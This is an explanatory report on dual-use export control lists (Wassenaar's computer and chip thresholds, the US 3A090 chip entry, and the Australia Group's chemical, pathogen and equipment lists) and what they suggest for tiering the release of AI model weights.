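# Dual-use export control lists as a precedent for tiering AI model release

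## Export control lists and the release of AI model weights

An export control list is an official list of goods, software and technical knowledge that nobody may send out of a country without a government licence. Many entries cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or weapons uses. These include lasers, bearings, machine tools and some fairly ordinary industrial chemicals. Governments want to allow trade in these items but keep some of them from some buyers, so the officials who write the lists have spent decades deciding which versions of a useful technology people can sell abroad without a licence.

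A similar decision has come up for artificial intelligence. A developer can publish a trained AI model as a file, and anyone who downloads it can keep and use the model indefinitely. A government that allowed this for some models and forbade it for others would need a rule for telling them apart, and export control lists are an obvious place to look for one.

### Licences and the people who grant them

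An export licence is a government's permission to send particular items abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and grants licences for dual-use items under them. In Britain, the Department for Business and Trade decides on licence applications.

According to the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026), an exporter applying for a British licence must state who will use the goods and for what purpose, and must supply enough technical detail for government experts to determine whether the item is on a control list. The Foreign Office then advises on matters such as human rights in the destination and the risk that the buyer will pass the goods on to somebody else, while the Ministry of Defence advises on the danger to British and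 allied forces. Officials must refuse a licence if they see a clear risk that the buyer might use the items for internal repression. Exporters filed 14,849 applications for the standard individual licence in 2025.

That standard licence covers one exporter, one recipient and specified items. Much of the trade in listed goods gets lighter treatment. Britain also issues open general licences, which have fixed terms that any exporter can use after registering. The National Law Review's *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* (2026) explains that the government merged two of these in June 2026 and added destinations including South Korea, Singapore and Chile, because a review of past decisions had found that officials consistently approved exports there. An exporter may therefore be able to send a listed machine to South Korea under an open licence but need a case-by-case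 decision to send it to another country. Listing an item means only that exporters need some form of permission. Exporting it without permission is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, though most British cases end in a financial settlement.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Governments rarely write their export control lists alone. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called an informal forum associated with NATO. Its members coordinated their national controls and reviewed proposed exports to the Soviet Union and other proscribed destinations. According to a declassified CIA paper from the 1980s, decisions on list revisions and licences had to be unanimous, so any member could veto them. CoCom's decisions were not binding on its members under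 international law.

CoCom lost its purpose when the Cold War ended. On 16 November 1993 its 17 members agreed to dissolve it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. They kept using its lists as the basis for national controls while they negotiated a replacement. Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia joined the talks in September 1995, and the governments reached agreement that December in Wassenaar, near The Hague. The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text dates from July 1996, when the group had 33 members, and its first control lists took effect that November. It now has 42 members and keeps two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods and technologies.

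Wassenaar is looser than CoCom, and its members do not aim it at any particular state. Members do not review each other's sales in advance. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, each state alone decides whether to allow a transfer. Every six months, members report to each other on their arms transfers to destinations outside the group, and on the transfers of certain dual-use items to those destinations that they made or refused.

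The Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons, is older than Wassenaar and has a different origin. In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had obtained at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries put export controls on these chemicals, but the controls differed between countries and buyers soon tried to evade them. Australia proposed a meeting to harmonise the controls, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985, according to the Australia Group's *History*. The members added biological agents in the early 1990s, after evidence that dual-use materials had gone into biological weapons programmes. Today 42 countries and the European Union take part.

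The other two groups of this type are the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987). Specialists call all four groups the multilateral export control regimes.

### What the regimes can require of a state

The export control regimes bind their members very little in law. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes them as informal groups that operate by consensus. Members agree on lists and guidelines, and each government then writes the entries into its own law and decides its own licence applications. The Australia Group's *Introduction* states that participants take on no legally binding obligations. Binding obligations come instead from international law and national statutes. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 and other international commitments require states to regulate this trade in some way but let them decide the content.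 An exporter who ships without a licence breaks the national statute.

In the European Union, the European Commission puts the regimes' entries into an annex to the EU's dual-use regulation. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object, which either can extend. If neither objects, the annex applies in every member state, though national authorities still grant the licences.

Because the regimes are not binding, a state can also control more than their lists cover. Since 2018 the United States has restricted sales of advanced semiconductors to China well beyond the agreed lists, and since 2023 China has imposed its own controls on critical minerals. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but its applications to the other three regimes stalled. Many countries outside a regime copy its lists. Albania and Montenegro, for example, declared in 2025 that they would adhere to the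 Australia Group's controls.

Wassenaar adopts controls by consensus, and SIPRI reports that Russia, a member, has used its position to veto new entries. Several major proposals have failed since 2022. SIPRI's chapter *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes a growing number of states, as well as the EU, adopting controls that Wassenaar members had proposed but could not pass. The EU's control list annex must reflect international commitments, so in May 2025 its member states confirmed commitments of their own outside the consensus process, and the Commission added a separate series of EU-only entries covering, among other things, quantum computers and very powerful chips.

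The regime is still active, though. According to the UK Government, 40 expert recommendations won consensus at the Wassenaar plenary of December 2025. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members also removed from the list certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they no longer thought had any military significance.

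### Four devices for drawing a line

The people who draft these controls work mainly with four devices.

A *parameter threshold* brings an item under control once a measured quantity passes a set number. Under the EU list that applies from 20 November 2026, a rechargeable cell needs a licence only if it stores more than 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). A cell that stores 400 watt-hours per kilogram therefore needs a licence under the old threshold but not under the new one. Wassenaar's thresholds for computers and chips work the same way, but with more complicated units.

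An *enumerated entry* names the controlled item itself. The same EU update added one chemical, 1,1,3,3-tetraethylguanidine, because it is a precursor for chemical weapons. Exporters compare a chemical's name with the list and don't have to measure anything. The entry doesn't cover related compounds that the list omits. Entries often combine names with numerical thresholds, since a threshold usually has to apply to a named kind of object, such as "rechargeable cells".

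A *catch-all control* requires a licence for an unlisted item because of what the exporter knows, suspects or is told by the government about its user or intended use. For example, if a firm learns that a customer wants its ordinary bearings, which fall below every control threshold, for a nuclear-armed missile, it needs a licence to export them. It would not need one to export identical bearings to a customer with no such plans. British authorities stopped 77 shipments of unlisted goods on such grounds in 2025.

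The *published exemption*, by contrast, removes information and software from control if they are already available to the public. Wassenaar's term for this is "in the public domain", and the US regulations' term is "published". A manufacturer needs a licence to email a foreign customer its private drawings for a controlled machine tool, but a bookshop can post the same customer a textbook on machine-tool design without one, because anyone can buy the book. The exemption does not cover physical goods, so a laser can still be controlled even if many people own one.

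### Model weights, open and closed

The AI models in question are large neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on an enormous quantity of numbers called weights or parameters. The developer starts with more or less random weights and runs the network on very large amounts of text, images or other data, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. After training, the weights are a file that people can copy like any other. Anyone with the file and adequate computers can run the model or train it further, for instance to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

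The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights file. Customers send their requests over the internet to computers the developer controls, so the developer can monitor requests, block some of them, or close an account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer gives up those powers and cannot undo the release, because deleting the original does not delete the copies. "Open" here refers only to the weights, and many developers release them but keep the training data and code private. Some arrangements fall in between, such as giving the file to a few chosen partners under contract, which is much more like an ordinary export.

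Discussions of AI rules also rely heavily on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The number is so large that people write it as a power of ten. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 10,000 such chips working together would take roughly four months. A developer can estimate training compute from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. It does not measure what the finished model can do, which requires separate testing.

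A tiered release rule would sort AI models into classes. Developers could publish the weights of models in some classes but not others, and classes in between might carry conditions. The rule's success would depend on its open-release criterion, the test that decides whether a developer may publish a given model's weights. Governments could write that test as a control list that, for example, sets a threshold for training compute or names particular abilities. They could instead have a panel of experts judge every model, or leave the choice to developers, as governments have largely done with publication of all kinds.

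An export licensing officer judges a transfer to a known recipient, but a developer who publishes model weights has no particular recipient in mind. Any release tiers modeled on export control lists have to deal with this difference.

People who work on AI governance have already looked to export control regimes for lessons, though mostly for purposes other than tiering model release. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the US–Russian START treaties on nuclear arms, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention and Wassenaar. It examines the purpose, powers and governance of each, and what happened when a state failed to comply, to learn how to design international agreements on AI and the institutions to run them. It mainly concludes that such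 agreements need strong means of verification. Wassenaar has no inspection or enforcement powers. The paper also warns that bodies that depend on consensus can end in gridlock and adapt slowly, citing Wassenaar as an example.

Wasil and colleagues treat Russia's blocking of new entries as non-compliance, which seems a little off, because the rules allow a member to withhold consent. That arguably makes their warning stronger, since a new AI body with the same rules would have the same problem even if every member obeyed them. They mention model weights only as something a state might want to keep secret during inspections. Their lessons concern who could agree on a list of AI models and how fast they could amend it. They say very little about what the entries should measure, or whether a list is a good way to decide about publication at all.

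The regimes have not gone much further. The Australia Group (2026) discussed artificial intelligence among other emerging technologies at its June 2026 plenary and noted "both its benefits and risks". The chair's statement announced no control on AI models.

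## The Wassenaar list and its performance thresholds for computers and chips

Of the four regimes, Wassenaar most directly covers the technology behind AI, because its dual-use list has entries for computers, chips and software. Over the years, officials have raised the performance threshold for computers as ordinary products passed it.

### How the list is organised

The dual-use part of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) is about 170 pages long and has nine numbered categories: special materials, materials processing, electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security, sensors and lasers, navigation and avionics, marine, and aerospace and propulsion. Each category has five lettered groups. Group A covers equipment and components, B the equipment for testing and producing them, C materials, D software, and E technology,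 which here means technical know-how such as drawings or manufacturing instructions.

An entry's code gives its place on the list. Entry 4.A.3.b is in category 4 (computers), group A (equipment), and covers digital computers above a certain speed. Some groups are empty, and others have gaps marked "Not used since 2011" or similar, because members delete entries without renumbering the rest. The US list keeps the same first digit and letter, so 3A090, the American entry for AI chips, is in category 3 (electronics), group A (equipment).

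The threshold can depend on the group. In the December 2022 edition, a computer needs a licence above 70 units of performance (defined later in this section), but the know-how for building computers, and software specially designed for that purpose, come under control for computers above 24. A manufacturer could sell a 50-unit computer abroad without a licence and still need one to send the customer unpublished instructions for making it. The list gives no reason for the gap, but presumably it exists because a buyer who knows how to build computers can make more of them.

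Some entries have no performance threshold. Entry 4.A.4 controls "neural computers" at any speed, but the list defines these as hardware that itself changes the strength and number of the connections between its components in response to earlier data. Despite the name, an ordinary chip that runs a neural network as software doesn't seem to meet this definition.

Members also place some items on a Sensitive List and, within it, a Very Sensitive List, which together took up about a dozen pages in 2022. Items on the main list already need an export licence, so these shorter lists mostly change how much governments tell each other, and neither obliges a member to refuse a sale. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003), a US Congressional Research Service report, explains that members report transfers of Sensitive List items to each other every six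 months and refused licences within 60 days. The US government collects this information from its exporters. According to *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, an American summary, firms must report sensitive items they ship to non-members, although some of those items can still leave under a licence exception. For the Very Sensitive List, Wassenaar's founding text asks members to exercise "extreme vigilance" and leaves the criteria to each of them.

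### MTOPS, the first measure

In the early 1990s governments began rating computers by *composite theoretical performance*, a peak speed that exporters calculated from a machine's design and expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992 the US Commerce Department defined a high-performance computer as one that exceeded 195 MTOPS, and exporters needed a licence for these machines.

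From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers, according to their membership of non-proliferation regimes, their relations with Washington and the risk that a computer would end up somewhere else. Most allies needed no licence, and countries such as Iran and North Korea could get almost nothing. The argument was mainly about the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. McLoughlin and Fergusson and the US General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, record these changes:

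| Year of change | Speed above which an exporter needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195, before the tiers |
| 1994 | 1,500, before the tiers |
| 1996 | Third tier: 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| 1999 | Third tier: 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | Third tier: 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | Third tier: 28,000 for all buyers |
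| 2001 | Third tier: 85,000 |
| 2002 | Third tier: 190,000 |

The thresholds rose mainly because ordinary computers kept getting faster. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop machines in 2001 at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, ten to thirty times the speed that had defined a high-performance computer nine years earlier. If officials had not raised the threshold, ordinary office computers would have required export licenses.

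GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how the administration arrived at the 28,000 MTOPS threshold. The fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and industry expected one running at 6,100 that autumn. Eight-processor computers running at 26,000 MTOPS were expected to be widely available in early 2001, and officials set the threshold slightly above that. They based it mainly on what would soon be widely sold, not on what a foreign army could do with that much computing power.

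A 1998 statute required the president to justify each increase in the computer threshold by reporting on the availability of such computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on American security. GAO found that the August 2000 justification mentioned 22 military uses. The study that officials had used as their source listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new threshold, and 47 of those needed speeds between the old civilian threshold and the new one. In separate testimony that year, GAO said it could not assess the 1999 increase because neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the terms on which the administration had based its justification.

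The increase to 190,000 MTOPS was less well supported. The administration predicted that ten named companies would be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors by early 2002. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only one of them, Unisys, was making such servers. Commerce had relied on what industry told it and had not formally studied *foreign availability*, meaning the supply of comparable items by countries outside the control. Little trade was being lost, since Commerce received 16 licence applications in 2001 for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them. GAO also learned that machines at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs. Defense officials said the administration had chosen the number based on the market and what it thought it could control.

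GAO was surely right that the officials skipped steps the law required. But a proper study of military applications might not have given them a usable threshold, because many of those applications ran on machines anyone could buy.

### Clusters, and whether they made the limit pointless

A second problem, which raising the threshold could not fix, was that buyers could link many small computers into a cluster. By 2000, people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the licence threshold for a single machine was 28,000. One such cluster was at a research centre in India, a third-tier country. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective.

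The State Department drew the same conclusion in 2002 and used it to defend the higher threshold, arguing that there was no point in blocking sales to countries that could build the equivalent themselves. GAO's 2002 review instead agreed with the Defense Department, which had found in October 2001 that a cluster did not match a purpose-built machine. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, had told GAO that clusters are easier to build than to operate, because without the manufacturer's software people must do by hand the scheduling and data handling that a commercial machine does automatically. So the control probably still made buyers use more time and skilled labour, which had some value but much less than denying them the computing power.

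Critics had proposed other criteria for the controls. A 1995 Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments recommended, as a short-term measure, thresholds tied to militarily important applications. Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001) reported a Pentagon recommendation to drop limits based solely on processing power and restrict computer exports by their software. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the computer controls altogether, but he kept them because the 1998 statute required them. By 2002 almost everyone involved thought MTOPS was obsolete, but the commerce secretary, Donald Evans, told GAO that replacing or abolishing it would need a change in the law.

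### Adjusted peak performance

Adjusted Peak Performance replaced the old formula in 2006. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), the old formula overstated the performance of computers built from ordinary processors relative to true supercomputers. Exporters sometimes needed a manufacturer's confidential design details to apply it, and even then experts disagreed about the result. The bureau wanted a single-number rating that was easy to calculate, independent of software, and open to government audit.

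*Adjusted peak performance* (APP) counts only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations use. An exporter calculates it in these steps:

1. For each processor, take the number of such operations it can perform in one clock cycle and multiply by the number of cycles per second. This gives its rate, R.
2. Multiply R by a weight, W. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies the same calculation to a long row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other.
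3. Add the results for all the processors: APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second. The bureau gave vector machines a weight of 0.9 because they achieved a high share of their theoretical speed on the applications it cared about.

The bureau's guide works through an example with an AMD Opteron processor. It runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and performs two operations per cycle, so R is 5.2 billion operations per second, or 0.0052 teraflops. It isn't a vector processor, so its APP is 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 processors of this speed has an APP of about 6.39 WT, above the licence threshold at the time of 0.75 WT.

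If a customer instead puts 4,096 of the same processors into 1,024 ordinary servers, four to a server, and connects them by Ethernet, the standard office network, the rating is only 0.00624 WT. Exporters count only the fastest single server when machines are linked by standard networks. The Cray's processors all count because they communicate over a specially designed network. Six years after GAO had called the controls ineffective because of clusters, the new formula rated a cluster by its fastest server alone. This was a fairly realistic choice, since a firm selling a thousand servers may not know how the buyer will connect them, but it meant giving up control of total computing power.

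Members have also raised the APP threshold, which was 70 WT by December 2022, more than ninety times the 2006 figure. A machine without vector processors reaches 70 WT at about 233 trillion 64-bit operations per second. APP is still a routine part of selling computers, and AMD (2026) publishes APP values for its server processors so that customers can check them.

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) counts only operations on numbers at least 64 bits long, but training a neural network mostly involves multiplying 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has an APP of zero, however fast it is, so a government that wanted to control AI chips would need another formula.

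### The American chip entry, 3A090

The Bureau of Industry and Security added entry 3A090 to the US list in October 2022 without going through Wassenaar. Under the first version, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it met two conditions. Its processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, a condition included because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together.

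Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sold a chip called the A100 that met both conditions. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later offered a similarly modified version of its faster H100, called the H800. Both modified chips complied with the rule and kept all of the low-precision arithmetic speed that training mostly uses. The H800 lost most of the H100's 64-bit speed, which matters far more for scientific simulations than for AI.

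In October 2023 the bureau dropped the data-exchange condition and based the entry on two measures. *Total processing performance* (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second. The factor of 2 is needed because each step contains two operations. The A100 performs 312 trillion steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 312 × 8 = 4,992. *Performance density* is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

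A chip falls into the stricter class if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The density test makes it harder to avoid the controls by replacing one large chip with several small ones of the same quality. A second class covers chips below those thresholds with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers to China could notify the US Bureau of Industry and Security about these chips instead of applying for a licence.

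Nvidia again redesigned its chips for China. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, slightly below the second class on both tests. The rule excluded gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800, but Nvidia's best one, the RTX 4090, reached that threshold, so the company released a Chinese version with part of the chip disabled and a TPP of roughly 4,700.

The H20 also had more memory bandwidth than the H100, so it could move data to and from its memory faster. TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China after all, and the letter described the chips it covered by their memory and interconnect speeds. By August officials were granting licences for the H20. In January 2026 the bureau began to consider licence applications case by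 case for sales of some much faster chips, including Nvidia's H200, to Chinese buyers.

Officials had repeatedly raised the MTOPS threshold as commercial computers got faster. For AI chips, they kept the threshold of 4,800 in total processing performance when they rewrote the rule in 2023, and Nvidia designed a slower chip that fell below it. This sort of redesign is legal and predictable, and arguably it means the threshold is working, since Chinese customers did get a slower chip for training. The control is weaker when it limits something the buyer can do without. Nvidia's A800 had slower connections between chips, which engineers can partly work around, and its H20 had less processing power, which matters less for running a model than for training it. The American rule of January 2025 on model weights also relied on a single number, 10^26 operations of training compute.

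### Waiting for forty-two governments

The United States had acted without Wassenaar before, but to loosen controls. In December 2000 the members raised the computer threshold from 6,500 to 28,000 MTOPS. A little over a year later the United States raised its threshold for third-tier countries to 190,000 without first getting the other members' agreement, while theirs stayed at 28,000. American firms could then sell some computers without a licence when competitors in other member states needed one. The European Union formally complained about the lack of consultation over an American relaxation, according to the McLoughlin and Fergusson report. State Department officials told GAO that acting alone might make it harder to reach consensus on other controls.

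Consensus therefore delays loosening as well as tightening, and a threshold that most members consider obsolete stays in place until all of them agree to change it. The members did reach consensus in 2005, when all of them, including Russia, accepted a proposal by the United States and Japan to adopt APP, about five years after GAO had reported wide agreement that MTOPS was outdated.

National procedure adds more delay. Amendments may take effect on different dates in different member countries, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*. The EU's 2025 update adopted the Wassenaar list dated 5 December 2024 (*Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, 2025) and entered into force on 15 November 2025 (Hogan Lovells, *EU updates dual-use control list*). Changes that all members had already agreed to therefore took more than eleven months to take effect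 in the EU.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the Russian vetoes that followed, made agreement among the members much harder to reach. They still amended the lists that December and have done so since, but mostly in areas where members had little strategic interest at stake. The entries that the chair named as updated in 2025 covered lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, but not advanced chips or quantum computers.

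Governments that wanted controls on those technologies began adding matching entries to their national lists. During 2024 Britain, France and Canada, among others, started to require export licences for quantum computers with 34 or more qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) and sufficiently low error rates. The same unusual number in several national lists suggests that officials had agreed on the text beforehand. In September 2024 the United States added similar controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, with an exception that lets exporters ship these items without a licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. This resembles the easier trade that a regime offers its members, except that the United States decides which countries' controls are equivalent.

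The EU-only entries followed in the November 2025 update, which the law firm Hogan Lovells says was the first to go beyond what the regimes had agreed. Governments outside Wassenaar have also acted alone. The University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) notes that Malaysia, for example, introduced controls on the export, transit and transhipment of high-performance AI chips on 14 July 2025.

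These parallel lists are quicker to change because a government that objects can stay out. But that government can also keep selling, so when twenty states share a threshold, a buyer can still go to the others. The twenty also have no common body to keep their thresholds the same when one of them wants to raise its own.

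## The Australia Group lists of pathogens, chemicals and equipment

Officials had to raise Wassenaar's computer threshold repeatedly because computers kept getting faster. The Australia Group, the regime against chemical and biological weapons, has mostly avoided this problem because it controls many items by name. A virus has no performance figure like a computer's speed, and its danger depends largely on which virus it is. Quantity is a poor guide because a laboratory can grow more from a small sample. A chemical's structure determines what a buyer can make from it. Equipment varies in size and construction, so the Group mostly controls it by measurable specifications.

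The Australia Group publishes five lists, covering precursor chemicals, chemical manufacturing facilities and equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, plant pathogens, and biological equipment. Related technology and software appear at the end of the two equipment lists.

The Australia Group also publishes the factors that members weigh when they add or remove an item. Members consider whether anyone has used or sought it for chemical or biological weapons, whether it has significant potential for that use, whether a control would hinder such weapons, and whether governments could enforce the control at a reasonable cost. The factors are not binding, but they start with an item's connection to weapons, whereas American officials based the MTOPS thresholds mainly on what would soon be on sale.

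### Chemicals by name

The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) covers 91 precursors, which are chemicals that can be used to make chemical weapons. Each entry identifies the chemical by name and Chemical Abstracts Service registry number. Many entries also show where the chemical appears in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The Group marks 25 entries as outside those schedules, including sodium fluoride, an ingredient of many toothpastes.

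The same chemical can have several names and more than one registry number, so a technical note extends each entry to every chemical with the same structural formula. In January 2023 the United States specified in its own regulations that this includes versions with unusual isotopes or a different arrangement of atoms in space, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023). A closely related chemical with a different formula still needs its own entry, so the list names seventeen members of one chemical family on separate lines.

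The precursor list sets no minimum concentration. Members agreed a separate policy on mixtures, which the US adopted in a 2001 Federal Register rule. The rule generally let exporters ship a mixture without a licence if each listed chemical made up less than 30 percent of its weight, up from 25 percent. Without a rule like this, the list would have put many household products under export control, including toothpaste, which contains well under one percent sodium fluoride, a listed chemical.

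A named list can also omit an item because of how its drafters defined the category. In July 2025 the Australia Group (2025) urged all countries to control exports of chloropicrin, a choking agent, after reports that Russia had used it against Ukraine. The Convention schedules chloropicrin, but it is not among the 91 precursors, presumably because that list covers ingredients for chemical weapons and chloropicrin is itself a weapon.

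### Equipment by size and construction

The list of chemical plant equipment is more like Wassenaar's, but it rarely uses a size threshold alone. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) requires a licence for a reaction vessel if it holds more than 100 and less than 20,000 litres and every surface that touches the chemicals is made of a listed corrosion-resistant material, such as glass or titanium. An ordinary steel tank of the same size falls outside the entry. Many legitimate factories also need corrosion-resistant vessels, so the entry covers a lot of innocent trade that licensing officers then have to sort. The list exempts equipment specially built for civil uses, such as food processing or water purification, if its design makes it unsuitable for weapons chemicals.

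Two further rules stop exporters from avoiding the thresholds by selling listed items as part of something larger. One covers an unlisted product whose main element is a listed component that the buyer could remove. The other covers a whole plant, of any size, designed to make a chemical weapon or a listed precursor. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) recounts how a network of Western suppliers helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in the late 1980s, and how the network's exposure led to much stricter controls. The whole-plant rule would apply to a sale like that even if every part fell below its own threshold.

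The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) sets controls using both size and containment, meaning features that keep organisms from escaping. A fermenter, a vessel for growing micro-organisms, is controlled at 20 litres or more if it can run without releasing an aerosol. Complete laboratories built to the two highest biosafety levels need a licence whatever their size. Containment protects vaccine factory staff as well as people making a weapon, so a licensing officer can infer very little about intent from it.

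The tier below the thresholds has no licence requirement. The Group's experts proposed items for governments to mention to industry in awareness-raising guidelines, including fermenters smaller than 20 litres, "with special emphasis on aggregate orders". A buyer can combine several small fermenters, which is the same problem that clusters posed for the computer controls. The Group relies on sellers to notice and report unusual orders instead of lowering the threshold, and this depends on sellers knowing about the guidelines.

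### Organisms, toxins and their genes

The March 2026 edition of the Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) has 57 entries for viruses, 22 for bacteria, 2 for fungi and 22 for toxins. Some entries cover a whole group, such as every member of the Ebolavirus genus. Others cover only part of the group they name. For example, the avian influenza entry covers only strains that the World Organisation for Animal Health, the European Union or a competent national regulator defines as highly pathogenic.

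A listed organism needs a licence only in certain forms, mainly as an isolated live culture (including a dormant or dried one) or in material deliberately contaminated with it. The controls apply whether the organism is natural, modified or built from scratch. The list includes the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists reconstructed decades after the pandemic.

The Australia Group's *List of Plant Pathogens for Export Control* (2022) works the same way for 18 organisms that attack crops, such as the fungus that causes rice blast.

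The pathogen list also has a less strict tier, called a warning list, which includes *Clostridium tetani*, the bacterium that causes tetanus. The bacterium lives in soil nearly everywhere, so requiring a licence would achieve little, but past weapons programmes acquired it and the Group thinks it deserves special caution.

Live cultures are not the only way to obtain an organism, because laboratories also trade in its genes. The two pathogen lists therefore control *genetic elements*, such as genomes and shorter pieces of genetic material, through their connection to a named organism or toxin. The human and animal list sets out three cases:

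- For a listed virus, it covers any gene specific to that virus and any product translated from the gene, such as a protein.
- For a listed bacterium or fungus, it covers a specific gene only if the gene is a significant hazard, directly or through its products, or could make another organism better able to cause disease.
- For a listed toxin, it covers any genetic element that codes for the toxin or one of its subunits.

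The list gives no reason for treating viruses more strictly. A likely reason is that most viruses have only a few genes, while a bacterium has thousands, most of which only keep the cell alive.

Members added the translated products of viral genes in March 2022. The text had previously covered only the genes' nucleic acid sequences. According to the US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2023, members changed both pathogen lists, but the plant list dated November 2022 still has the older wording.

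Under these clauses, adding one name to the list can control much more than the item named. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to control four marine toxins. A commenter asked whether this would also control the gene clusters that make them, and whether scientists had identified a specific biological pathway for any of the four. The bureau answered that any genetic element coding for a listed toxin was already controlled and that the text needed no clarification. The exporter still has to find out which genes those are.

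### What the lists leave out, and what members remove

Many controlled organisms and toxins are also medicines, or ingredients of them. A vaccine is exempt if a regulator in the country of manufacture or use has licensed it or authorised it for sale or for a clinical trial. Botulinum neurotoxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, but doctors use it to treat muscle disorders and wrinkles. It is exempt when a manufacturer has packed it as a clinical or medical product for human use and a state authority has approved it for sale. Both exemptions depend on a drug regulator, whose decision export officials can rely on instead of judging medicines themselves.

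Members can also remove an item from the list altogether, as they did with cholera toxin in 2022. According to the Federal Register rule, the toxin had no significant commercial or medical use when the Group first listed it, but biomedical researchers later came to use it widely. It is much less toxic to cells than ricin or botulinum toxin, it cannot pass from person to person, and it had never been the main focus of a weapons programme. The bureau concluded that the control's burden on research and public health was no longer justified.

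Growing civilian use had also driven up the MTOPS thresholds. But the members also dropped cholera toxin because it had little value as a weapon. Despite its popularity, they could have kept it under control and exempted the medical product, as they have with botulinum toxin.

At the same July 2022 meeting, the Group added the four marine toxins. The bureau reasoned that new methods and equipment had made these toxins easier to isolate and purify, and so easier for buyers to obtain. The Group later added neosaxitoxin, reasoning partly by analogy. According to the Federal Register (2024), the toxin is highly poisonous, resists heat and causes symptoms like those of two toxins already on the list.

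### The no-undercut rule

A list that many governments share lets them compare decisions. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) require a member to consult any other member that has refused an "essentially identical" export before approving its own. Members call this the no-undercut policy. For equipment, "essentially identical" means the same or similar specifications and performance, sold to the same recipient. For chemicals and organisms, it means the same chemical or agent and presumably the same recipient, though the wording is a little unclear.

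If Germany refuses to let a firm sell a 50-litre fermenter to a company abroad, and that company then asks a Japanese manufacturer for a similar one, Japan has to consult Germany before it can license the sale. Japan may learn why Germany was worried, but it can still approve the sale because each government makes its own final decision. Without this rule, a competitor in another member state would often make the sale instead, and governments might refuse fewer sales.

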